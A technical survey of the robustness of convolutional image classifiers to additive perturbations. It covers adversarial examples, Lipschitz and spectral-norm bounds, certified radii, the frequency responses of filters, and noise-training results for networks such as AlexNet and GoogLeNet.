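# Stability of convolutional networks under additive perturbations: Parseval networks and frequency-domain analysis

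## Perturbations, gain and frequency in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a program for recognising patterns in images and other signals that lie on a grid. An image classifier takes an array of pixel values x, computes a score for each class it has learned (cat, lorry, the digit 7), and predicts the class with the highest score. It computes these scores in a series of layers. A convolutional layer slides small arrays of weights, called filters, across the input and records a weighted sum at every position. A nonlinear step usually follows, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Sometimes there is also a pooling step, which reduces each small patch to its maximum or average. At the end, one or more fully connected layers turn the result into scores; in these layers, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. Training adjusts the weights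 to lower a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores badly.

An additive perturbation is a signal δ added to the input x, so that the network receives x + δ. Examples include sensor noise and faint patterns computed to make the network fail. The network is stable under additive perturbations if a small δ changes its output only a little.

Whether a perturbation δ is small depends on how its size is measured, and two measures are common. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), written ‖δ‖. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Two perturbations can have nearly the same ℓ2 size but very different ℓ∞ sizes. For example, a colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If these are scaled from 0 to 1, one step of an 8-bit image is 1/255. Changing every value by one step gives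 an ℓ∞ size of 1/255 and an ℓ2 size of √3072/255, about 0.22. Changing a single value by 55 steps gives about the same ℓ2 size but 55 times the ℓ∞ size.

### Random and adversarial perturbations

The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would push an image into a wrong class. They called the resulting images adversarial examples. An adversarial perturbation is an additive perturbation, limited in size, that is chosen to make the network err. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel raised the error rate of three small networks to 100%. With Gaussian noise of the same strength, the error rate was between 2.2% and 2.6%, compared with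 roughly 2% on clean images. Those three networks had no convolutional layers, but the same search also worked on AlexNet, a convolutional classifier of photographs, with changes that a viewer could hardly see.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains adversarial examples with a single weighted sum. If the sum has n weights of average magnitude m, and each input value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. If the signs of the moves are random, the contributions mostly cancel. The average change is then zero, and a typical change is only about εm√n when the weights have similar magnitudes. The aligned change is therefore larger by a factor of √n, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, even though both perturbations have ℓ∞ size ε.

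Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this reasoning to a whole network by treating the loss as if it were linear near x:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

It costs one gradient computation. With ε = 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, it gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15%. For a truly linear classifier of two classes it is exactly the worst perturbation. For a deep network it is a first-order approximation, and Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, derive it that way: replace the loss by its tangent at x, then maximise under an ℓ∞ limit. (Under an ℓ2 limit the same calculation produces a step along the gradient itself.)

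Networks may not be that linear, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the linear pieces that make up a ReLU network's output along a straight line through the input space. An image and its FGSM counterpart usually lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result counts against the literal version of that assumption, but a function with many slight bends can still be nearly linear, so the number of pieces doesn't show how good the linear approximation is.

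Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies less on the approximation. It takes many small FGSM-like steps, recomputing the gradient at each one, and brings the perturbation back within the allowed size whenever a step exceeds it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from many random starting points, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

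Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop: at every step, perturb the current images against the current network, then update the weights on the perturbed versions. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST and cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same ℓ∞ size left it at 86% or worse, as the cancellation argument would predict. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training at large ε gave no protection against PGD, and trained against PGD instead. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, with ℓ∞ size 8 on the 0–255 scale. (The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so the robustness had a price.)

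The drop from 56.1% to 45.8% shows the weakness of measuring robustness by attack. A stronger attack lowers the measured accuracy, and nobody knows how far the strongest one would lower it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) finds the same weakness in adversarial training. Because an attack only approximates the worst case, the training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and gives no guarantee of robustness. The paper puts the current record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, as measured by attack, at 74%.

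### Gain, and the product bound

A guarantee has to cover every δ at once, including those that no attack has tried. The gain of a layer for a given perturbation is the factor by which the layer enlarges or shrinks it. The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the largest such factor over all pairs of inputs, that is, the smallest L for which

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for every x and every δ.

When a perturbation δ is added to the input x of a linear layer Wx + b, the output changes by exactly Wδ, because the constant b cancels. Any matrix W stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions, with a rotation or reflection before and after. The stretching factors are its singular values, and the largest, called the spectral norm, is the layer's worst-case gain in ℓ2. Power iteration is a standard way to estimate it. The method starts with a random vector, applies W and then its transpose,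 rescales the result, and repeats until the vector converges to the direction of greatest stretch.

Most other components are simpler. The ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. Max-pooling also has constant 1 if the patches do not overlap. If they overlap, a single pixel can affect several outputs, so *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) includes a factor of √n, where n is the largest number of patches that share a pixel. Batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number at test time, so its constant is the largest absolute value of these multipliers.

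To combine the layers, apply the definition twice. If f has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂, then

‖g(f(x + δ)) − g(f(x))‖ ≤ L₂‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖δ‖.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives this proof in slightly different notation. The proof extends to any number of layers, so the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. Where a network adds two branches together, as residual networks do, the constants of the branches add. Cisse and colleagues point out that the resulting bound can grow exponentially with depth. For example, ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024.

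The product bound may be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound is exact only if, throughout the network, the perturbation leaving each layer points in the direction the next layer stretches most, and ordinary training does nothing to align these directions.

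The ReLU is a second reason the spectral-norm bound can be loose. Units that stay at zero for both x and x + δ pass on none of the perturbation, so near a particular image a layer may amplify δ by much less than its spectral norm. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) computed bounds that take this into account for an MNIST network, a CIFAR-10 network and AlexNet. For small perturbations the local bound was well below the spectral-norm bound, and it rose towards it as the perturbation grew.

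The gap between an upper bound and the true Lipschitz constant is hard to determine for large networks. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proved that computing the constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. That paper's refined bounds were up to 8 times smaller than the plain product, but they were still enormous for networks of the size used in computer vision, and how far they exceeded the true value remained unknown. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) calculated a bound of 9.67 × 10¹² for GoogLeNet, a deep photograph classifier, while the largest ratio between output change and input change in a sample of inputs was 4.84 × 10⁻². The true constant can be anywhere between the two, because sampling is a poor way to find a worst case.

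Tsuzuku and colleagues used a better probe, searching for the steepest gradient of a small convolutional network. Their product bound was about 39.9 times the steepest gradient they found. The ratio fell to 1.42 for a network they had trained to keep its guarantees tight, so the looseness is partly a property of the weights, and training can remove much of it. A large product bound on an ordinary network proves very little about whether the network is stable or unstable. Szegedy and colleagues had warned that small bounds rule out adversarial examples but large bounds do not imply that they exist.

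### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

How small is small enough depends on the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the next highest score. Let δ change the predicted class's score by a and some rival's score by b. The prediction is safe against that rival as long as b − a stays below the gap between them. The Lipschitz constant limits both changes together, a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖², and under that limit b − a is greatest when the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions, a = −L‖δ‖/√2 and b = L‖δ‖/√2. Then

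b − a = √2 · L‖δ‖.

No rival starts closer than the margin, so no perturbation shorter than

margin / (L√2)

can change the prediction. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this in essentially the same way. The result is a certified radius, a perturbation size below which the prediction provably cannot change, and the only thing to compute for a new image is its margin.

If L = 1, a radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, requires a margin of √2 × 0.141, or about 0.2. Many unconstrained networks have far larger margins, but their L is larger too. For example, multiplying all the weights and offsets of the final layer by 100 increases both L and every margin a hundredfold, which leaves the radius unchanged.

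Brau and colleagues show that a margin alone is a poor measure of robustness. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. By the formula above, that network's L must be at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 100. On the same image, a network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, and a margin of 0.34 is enough to certify that radius.

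If L is loose by some factor, the certified radius shrinks by the same factor. In the ordinary network of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation an attack needed was 0.97, about 80 times larger. They then added √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class before computing the training loss, so that the network could reach a low loss only by certifying radius c. The median certified radius rose to 1.02.

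A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so a network that mistakes a cat for a lorry with a wide margin still has a certificate for "lorry". The usual summary figure is therefore certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

### Frequency response

For a convolutional layer there is a second way to read the spectral norm, one that also reveals which perturbations the layer amplifies. Start with one input channel, one filter h and a signal of N samples in a row. Assume circular padding, which treats the signal as if its two ends were joined. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites the signal as a sum of N waves:

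X[k] = Σ x[n] · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

X[k] is the strength and phase of the wave that completes k cycles over the length of the signal. (The complex exponential packs a cosine and a sine into one number.)

Now feed a single wave, x[n] = e^(2πikn/N), into the filter. The output at position n is Σ h[m] · e^(2πik(n−m)/N), summed over the filter's weights. The part that depends on n comes out of the sum, and what remains is the input wave times a fixed number

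H[k] = Σ h[m] · e^(−2πikm/N).

So the filter turns a wave into the same wave, rescaled and shifted in phase. Because any signal is a sum of waves and the filter is linear, Y[k] = H[k] · X[k] at every frequency k, which is the convolution theorem. The numbers H[k] are the filter's frequency response, and |H[k]| is its gain at frequency k.

By Parseval's formula, the squared length of a signal equals the sum of |X[k]|² divided by N. The filter multiplies each term of that sum by |H[k]|², so it multiplies the squared length of a perturbation by at most the largest |H[k]|². A perturbation containing only the frequency where |H[k]| is largest reaches this bound. The filter's worst-case gain, its spectral norm, is therefore the peak magnitude of its frequency response.

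White noise consists of independent random values with mean zero and equal variance, and on average it has the same energy at every frequency. The filter therefore multiplies its expected squared length by the average of |H[k]|², so the gain for white noise is the root mean square of the frequency response. By Parseval's formula, applied to the filter's weights, this equals √(Σ h[m]²), the Euclidean length of the list of weights.

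The smoothing filter [1, 2, 1]/4 replaces each sample with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. It leaves a constant signal unchanged and reduces the fastest possible wave, +1, −1, +1, −1, to (1 − 2 + 1)/4 = 0. For a wave that advances by an angle ω per sample, the gain is (1 + cos ω)/2, which peaks at 1 when ω = 0. The white-noise gain is √(1 + 4 + 1)/4 = 0.61.

The difference filter [1, −1] subtracts neighbouring samples, and its gain at frequency ω is 2|sin(ω/2)|. The gain is 0 for a constant signal and peaks at 2 for a signal that alternates in sign at every sample. Its white-noise gain is √2, or about 1.41.

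| Filter | Gain, constant signal | Gain, alternating signal | Worst-case gain | White-noise gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 1]/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| [1, −1] | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Both in succession | 0 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The last row shows the product bound in terms of frequency. The peak gains of the smoothing and difference filters multiply to 2, but each filter peaks at the frequency where the other has zero gain. Together they are equivalent to the single filter [1, 1, −1, −1]/4, whose gain on a long signal peaks at about 0.77, at a middle frequency. White-noise gains do not multiply either, because the noise is no longer white after the first filter. Their product is 0.61 × 1.41 = 0.87, while the actual combined gain is 0.50.

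The peak is also fairly close to the white-noise gain in each row, because the ratio of the two is at most √K for a filter with K weights. A 3 × 3 filter on one channel can therefore amplify the worst perturbation at most 3 times as much as random noise. The enormous difference that Szegedy and colleagues found between adversarial and random perturbations must have another source, such as sums over many inputs or the combined effect of several layers.

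The same argument applies to images, with two-dimensional waves. A real layer usually has many channels, so H[k] is a matrix at each frequency instead of a number. Most real layers also pad the image with zeros instead of joining its edges. The peak is still an upper bound if it is taken over all frequencies, not only the N on the grid, because a zero-padded convolution is a circular convolution on a larger image with part of the output discarded.

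### Stability and invariance

Stability, which is easily confused with invariance, means that every small perturbation δ changes a function's output by at most a small amount. A function is invariant to a transformation, such as a shift by one pixel, if applying it to the input leaves the output unchanged. Invariance covers only a stated family of transformations, and the changes they make to the input need not be small in ℓ2 or ℓ∞. For example, shifting the alternating signal +1, −1, +1, −1 by one sample flips the sign of every value, so the difference has twice the norm of the original signal, even though the two signals look almost the same.

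A function can have a small Lipschitz constant without being invariant to shifts, and vice versa. The identity function has Lipschitz constant 1 but is not shift-invariant. The function that sums all N samples and multiplies the total by 1,000 is invariant to circular shifts, but its Lipschitz constant is 1,000√N. A convolution with circular padding is not shift-invariant either, because its output shifts along with its input. A later step, such as averaging over all positions, is needed to discard the position. A constant function has both properties, and Tsuzuku and colleagues note that their training would favour such a function if the required radius c were set extremely high.

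## Filter spectra and noise in GoogLeNet, AlexNet and smaller networks, 2015

The frequency response of a filter depends only on its weights, so anyone with a trained network can calculate it. Heravi, Aghdam and Puig (2015), in *Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain*, calculated it for several image classifiers to find out why a barely visible perturbation can change a prediction. As far as they knew, nobody had analysed convolutional networks this way before. The usual method is to add noise to test images and count the errors, which measures stability without explaining it. That method is also slow. They estimated that testing ten noise strengths, with 100 noisy copies of each of 150,000 photographs at each strength, would mean running a network on 150 million images.

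### Two edge filters

As an introductory example, Heravi and colleagues compared Sobel and Prewitt, two classic 3 × 3 edge-detection filters. Both subtract the column of pixels on one side from the column on the other, and both combine three rows to smooth the result. Sobel weights the rows 1, 2, 1, while Prewitt weights them 1, 1, 1. Vertically, Sobel is therefore the smoothing filter [1, 2, 1], which has zero gain for a pattern that alternates from row to row. Prewitt's gain for the same pattern is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, a third of its gain for a pattern that is constant down the column. Heravi and colleagues reasoned that high frequencies in an image usually come from noise, and concluded that Sobel tolerates noise better.

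For white noise this is slightly wrong. If both filters are scaled to give the same output on a steady slope in brightness, the white-noise gain, which is the Euclidean length of the weights, is √12/4, or about 0.87, for Sobel and √6/3, about 0.82, for Prewitt. Prewitt lets through more of the very highest vertical frequencies but less of the middle ones, and white noise has equal energy at all frequencies.

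### The spectrum of a minimal perturbation

The filters in a network's first layer have three dimensions: height, width and colour channel. Heravi and colleagues took a three-dimensional Fourier transform of each one and plotted its magnitude. They then needed a perturbation to compare with the filters. They took GoogLeNet, already trained on the ImageNet photographs, and retrained only its final layer on Caltech101, a smaller collection of object photographs. For one Caltech101 image they searched for the δ that minimised

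ψ + λ‖δ‖.

While the network still predicts the correct class, ψ is a constant β times that class's score, so the search lowers the score. Once the prediction changes, ψ is the wrong class's lead over the correct one, and the search keeps that lead small. The second term keeps the perturbation short.

The resulting δ had energy at almost every frequency, and the first seven filters of GoogLeNet's first layer passed almost every frequency, including high ones. A convolution multiplies the spectrum of δ by the filter's response, so Heravi and colleagues concluded that the first layer passes the perturbation on, slightly weakening only some frequencies. They also concluded that max-pooling may strengthen the perturbation's high frequencies, and that the perturbation reaches the last convolutional layer, where it can alter the scores. They reported similarly broad filters in several other networks.

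However, the worst case depends on the height of a filter's peak response, so a broad response does not make the filter unstable. For example, a filter that copies its input passes every frequency with a gain of exactly 1. The plots were meant to show which frequencies get through.

The plots also leave out phase. Randomising the phases of δ while keeping the amplitude of every frequency produces a perturbation of the same length, and any single-channel filter amplifies it by the same factor. But its direction is largely random, and random directions rarely fool a network. So the magnitude spectrum alone can't explain why δ fools the network when ordinary noise of the same size doesn't.

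A first-layer filter slides across the image but sums over colour, the third axis of the transform. Multiplying the two three-dimensional spectra therefore corresponds to a larger convolution, and the network keeps only one slice of it.

### Gaussian noise and blurring

The noise test covered six networks. Two classified CIFAR-10 images and had the same architecture but different loss functions. One used the hinge loss, which penalises rival classes whose scores come too close to the correct class's score. The other used the softmax loss, which turns the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. Two more, IRCV and IDSIA, classified German traffic signs. The last two were AlexNet and GoogLeNet, both adapted to Caltech101.

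For each network, Heravi and colleagues kept only the test images that it classified correctly without noise. They made 100 noisy copies of each image at each of 11 strengths, from σ = 1 to σ = 40, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise on the 0–255 scale. At σ = 1, a pixel value hardly ever changes by more than 4 levels. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column gives results after further training on noisy images.

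| Network | Clean accuracy | σ = 1 | σ = 10 | σ = 20 | σ = 40 | σ = 40, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRCV (traffic signs) | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 94.3 | 81.4 | 87.2 |
| IDSIA (traffic signs) | 98.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 94.2 | 81.6 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-10, hinge loss | 79.8 | 99.7 | 91.7 | 71.7 | 30.1 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10, softmax loss | 78.6 | 99.7 | 93.6 | 77.7 | 42.4 | 83.7 |
| AlexNet | 87.4 | 100.0 | 97.7 | 91.4 | 65.2 | – |
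| GoogLeNet | 91.5 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 92.7 | 75.2 | – |

The noisy columns cover only the images that the network classified correctly without noise. The hinge network's 30.1% at σ = 40 is therefore 30.1% of the 79.8% it classified correctly, or about 24% of the whole test set.

Heravi and colleagues stressed that four of the six networks made some mistakes even at σ = 1. Any classifier will make a few such mistakes, because some test images lie so close to a boundary between classes that even the faintest noise pushes some of their noisy copies across it. Error rates of 0.1% to 0.3% mean that such images are rare.

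They found no simple rule for making a network stable. IRCV uses ReLUs and IDSIA uses tanh, a function that flattens large values, yet their results are almost identical. The two architectures also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tanh. Larger inputs did not guarantee stability either. At σ = 40, the traffic-sign networks, which take 48 × 48 images, did better than AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which take images more than four times as wide. Heravi and colleagues attributed this to traffic signs being simpler objects in fewer classes.

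Heravi and colleagues next blurred the noisy images with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter before classifying them. At σ = 1 the blur cut the CIFAR-10 softmax network's accuracy from 99.7% to 90.7%. At σ = 40 it raised accuracy from 42.4% to 65.3%, and it began to help between σ = 10 and σ = 15. AlexNet lost less at σ = 1 (100.0% to 98.4%) and gained less at σ = 40 (65.2% to 73.8%). Their explanation is that the blur weakens middle frequencies as well as high ones. When there is little noise, the blur damages the middle frequencies more than the noise does, and small CIFAR-10 images have little detail to lose.

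The white-noise gain gives a rough check on this. For a blur with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, the gain, which is the Euclidean length of the nine weights, is about 0.64, so the blur reduces noise of σ = 40 to about σ = 26. The softmax network's 65.3% is close to the 67.8% it reached on unblurred noise of σ = 25. AlexNet's 73.8% is much further from its 86.7% at σ = 25, and matches its result at σ = 35. One possible reason is that AlexNet already averaged away much of the high-frequency noise, so most of the harm came from lower frequencies, which the blur leaves alone. Later defences took high-frequency filtering much further.

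### Training on noisy images

A fixed blur lowers accuracy on clean images, so Heravi and colleagues tried to train the networks to filter noise themselves. They made 10 noisy copies of each training image, with σ drawn from 1, 5, 10 and 20, and continued training the four smaller networks on them. They report freezing the fully connected layers so that only the convolutional filters could change.

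The hinge network's accuracy rose from 30.1% to 85.0% at σ = 40, twice the strongest noise it had trained on. The softmax network's rose from 42.4% to 83.7%, and the traffic-sign networks, which had less room to improve, gained about 5 points. Clean accuracy fell only from 79.8% to 78.2% for the hinge network and rose slightly for IRCV. Unlike the blur, this training did not reduce accuracy at low noise levels, apart from occasional differences of 0.1 points.

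Heravi and colleagues then averaged the spectra of the first-layer filters before and after this training. In the IRCV network and both CIFAR-10 networks, the average spectrum became more concentrated, so the filters passed fewer frequencies. They attributed the improvement to this narrowing.

The evidence for that step is a correlation. Every convolutional layer could change, but the published spectra cover only the first. The plots show the concentration but come with no measure of bandwidth. The spectrum of a linear filter also can't show what the ReLUs and pooling steps do to the noise afterwards.

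In 2017 the same group, Aghdam, Heravi and Puig, published a second version of the study, *Studying Stability of Different Convolutional Neural Networks Against Additive Noise*, with identical noise and fine-tuning figures but without the blurring test. They also gave a second reason for the improvement, that the classification layer adjusts its decision boundary to the noisy images. This contradicts the first version, in which the fully connected layers were frozen. If the classification layer did change, some of the jump from 30.1% to 85.0% may be unrelated to the filters.

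The 2017 paper is also more cautious about frequency. It argues that removing only the high frequencies won't make a network stable, since additive noise can occupy all frequencies, and that high frequencies also matter for accuracy. It holds that frequency response alone isn't enough to judge a filter. The order of the channels is arbitrary and changes the spectrum along the third axis, but the paper found that the noise-trained spectra stayed more concentrated after reordering.

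Changing the filters' spectra directly would better test whether they affect robustness. Guo and Ouyang (2020), in *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization*, constrained the spectra during training and reported that this helped against adversarial perturbations. Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, also regularised filter frequencies, and reported that their networks relied more on low-frequency information such as shapes.

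In *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, Gavrikov and Keuper compared 71 public models trained to resist attacks with ordinarily trained models of the same architectures. The first layer of the robust models consistently formed filters that could remove part of a perturbation, which fits the 2015 explanation. But the deepest layers also differed strongly between the two groups, so first-layer filtering is unlikely to be the whole mechanism.

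### Noise training without an attack

Neither version of the study reports an attack on the noise-trained networks. Their new stability may not have extended to adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that training on random noise barely helped against them on MNIST, and a later experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests the same.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained convolutional networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, with and without random noise on the training images. Their weakest noise was uniform within ±0.1 on a 0–1 scale, which corresponds to a σ of about 15 on a 0–255 scale, well within the range Heravi and colleagues used. They then moved each test image along the gradient of the loss to try to change the prediction. Across nine pairs of classes, this attack could flip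 a median of 90.0% of correctly classified test images for the ordinary networks and 95.3% for the noise-trained ones. The average perturbation needed was smaller after noise training in all nine pairs.

These figures give good reason to doubt that the gains in the 2015 table would carry over to attacks. They don't prove that noise training makes networks more fragile, because testing one direction per image can miss shorter perturbations and the two averages cover different sets of images.

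### The factor of √d

A network can tolerate random noise much larger than the smallest perturbation that fools it. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) distinguished the two kinds of robustness and showed that, for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise is greater by a factor of order √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended the result to nonlinear classifiers with nearly flat decision boundaries in *Robustness of classifiers*.

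Let an image lie at distance ρ from a flat decision boundary, and let u be the direction of length 1 that points straight at the boundary. An adversarial perturbation goes along u and needs length ρ. A perturbation of length t in some other direction v, also of length 1, advances only t(u · v) towards the boundary. If v is random, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so the square of its component along u averages 1/d, and u · v typically has magnitude 1/√d. Setting the advance equal to ρ gives

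t ≈ ρ√d.

This is the same factor as in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum, but here it applies to ℓ2 size. It is about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

If the attacker can instead search a random m-dimensional subspace for the best direction, the shortest successful perturbation has length about ρ√(d/m), because the part of u inside the subspace has length about √(m/d). When m is 1% of d, this is only about 10 times ρ, so an attacker confined to a small random part of the input space is still dangerous.

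The same picture predicts how often Gaussian noise causes an error. Noise with standard deviation σ in each value has total length of about σ√d, but its component along u has standard deviation σ, however large d is. The probability of crossing the boundary is

Φ(−ρ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At ρ = 2σ this is 2.3%, which happens to be AlexNet's error rate at σ = 10 in the table above. If its boundaries were flat, AlexNet could have had that error rate with every image only 20 units from a boundary on the 0–255 scale. Spread over the 154,587 values of its 227 × 227 input, a perturbation of length 20 changes each value by about 0.05 levels, far less than one step of an 8-bit image. The real distances surely vary, but 97.7% accuracy under visible noise doesn't rule out tiny adversarial perturbations.

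A single flat decision boundary cannot describe the effect of strong noise. With such a boundary, noise would cause errors at most half the time, but the hinge network misclassified 69.9% of the noisy copies at σ = 40. With ten classes, noise can push an input across any of several boundaries, which may also be curved.

Fawzi and colleagues described how much the boundary bends by its curvature κ, defined as 1 divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary at its most sharply bent point. Their proof requires κρ to be at most 0.2m/d divided by a constant that is at least 1. For a single random direction in a 224 × 224 photograph, this limit is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. They could not measure κ in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries of three classifiers. In these slices, the boundaries looked nearly flat except where those of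 different classes met.

Their measurements support the formula over the range they tested. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, they divided the shortest perturbation found in a random m-dimensional subspace by the prediction ρ√(d/m). The average ratio stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 as m fell from d to d/100. For a photograph, d/100 is still about 1,500 dimensions, far more than the one dimension of a single random direction.

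In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) added Gaussian noise to the brightest pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs and increased it until VGG-19, a deep image classifier, changed its prediction 15% of the time. The noise strength needed was mostly between 0.5√d and 2√d times the estimated distance to the decision boundary, though it could exceed the upper limit for images with many white pixels.

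For each image whose prediction their attack could change, Sutton and colleagues drew 2,000 random perturbations up to 10 times as long as the adversarial one. On ImageNet photographs, at least one of the 2,000 changed the prediction for only 2.5% of these images with ResNet50 and 1.4% with VGG-19. On the CIFAR-10 pairs, the median was about 41%. The random perturbations do much less harm than the adversarial ones, as the theory predicts. But the CIFAR-10 figure is far higher than the roughly one image in 30,000 that the formula gives for a flat boundary at the measured distance. Either the boundaries bend towards the image in other directions, or the true distance is much shorter than the one the attack found by searching along a single gradient.

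## AlexNet's worst-case bound and the scattering transform

A worst-case bound covers every perturbation, unlike a test with random noise. But for an ordinary trained network the bound can be too large to be useful, as an early calculation for AlexNet shows. The scattering transform, a convolutional network whose filters come from a formula instead of training, has a bound of exactly 1.

### A bound for each layer of AlexNet

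AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Szegedy and colleagues bounded the gain of each layer by its spectral norm. A convolutional layer with C input channels and D output channels has a D × C frequency response matrix at each frequency, and they took the largest singular value of these matrices over all frequencies.

The first layer needs a larger matrix because its filters move 4 pixels at a time (a stride of 4), so they produce outputs at only 1 in 16 of the possible positions. At these positions, 16 different waves are indistinguishable and their contributions add up. The matrix therefore has 16 columns for each of the 3 colour channels and one row for each of the 96 filters.

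The middle column of the table gives their bounds. The last column comes from *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, which applied the same method in 2018 to another trained copy of AlexNet and stopped after the last convolutional layer.

| Layer | Bound, 2013 | Bound, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 0.26 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 6.78 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 6.54 |
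| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 13.39 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 16.09 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | – |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | – |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | – |
| Product, convolutions only | 15,900 | 2,510 |
| Product, all layers | 793,000 | – |

With L = 793,000, an image with a margin of 10 has a certified radius of 10/(793,000 × √2), or about 0.000009. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image is one step in one colour value of one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that change has a length of about 0.004, so the certificate doesn't cover any change to an 8-bit image.

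The evidence that AlexNet is unstable comes from the adversarial attack rather than the worst-case bound. Over 64 images, Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial perturbations with an average root-mean-square size of 0.0065, which is a length of about 2.5 for a 224 × 224 colour image. If such a perturbation erases a margin of 10, the Lipschitz constant must be at least 10/(2.5 × √2), or about 2.8. The attack is therefore compatible with a constant hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the product bound.

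Szegedy and colleagues also concluded from the first layer's bound of 2.75 that instability can appear as early as that layer. A single layer's bound is weak evidence for this because it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. When only a ReLU separates two layers, doubling the first layer's weights and offsets and halving the second layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged. In AlexNet, this would change the bounds of the third and fourth convolutions from 7 and 7.5 to 14 and 3.75.

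The product may be too small to be a valid upper bound. Szegedy and colleagues gave max-pooling a constant of 1, but AlexNet's pooling patches overlap, with up to four sharing a pixel. Each of its three pooling steps can therefore double a distance, which would multiply the product by up to 8.

Their printed formula for a layer with stride Δ also divides by Δ², where Parseval's formula requires Δ. A layer that copies every fourth pixel in each direction shows the error. An image whose only nonzero pixel is at a copied position keeps its length, so the layer's spectral norm is 1, but the printed formula gives 1/4. If the table follows the formula as printed, the first layer's 2.75 should be 11. With both corrections, the product is about 25 million. This product leaves out AlexNet's contrast normalisation, for which they derived a separate bound but gave no number. The 2018 calculation follows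 the same derivation for strides, so its first-layer figure may have the same problem.

### How much of the bound AlexNet uses

The 2018 paper also measured AlexNet's sensitivity to small perturbations of real photographs. At any given image, each ReLU is either on or off and each pooling patch has one largest value. Deleting the rows and columns that belong to inactive units therefore reduces the network to a product of matrices, whose largest singular value is the exact worst-case gain for very small perturbations of that image. Unlike the product of spectral norms, this calculation accounts for the ReLUs and the alignment between layers. Over 500 ImageNet photographs, the largest gain was 1.44, compared with a bound of 2,510.

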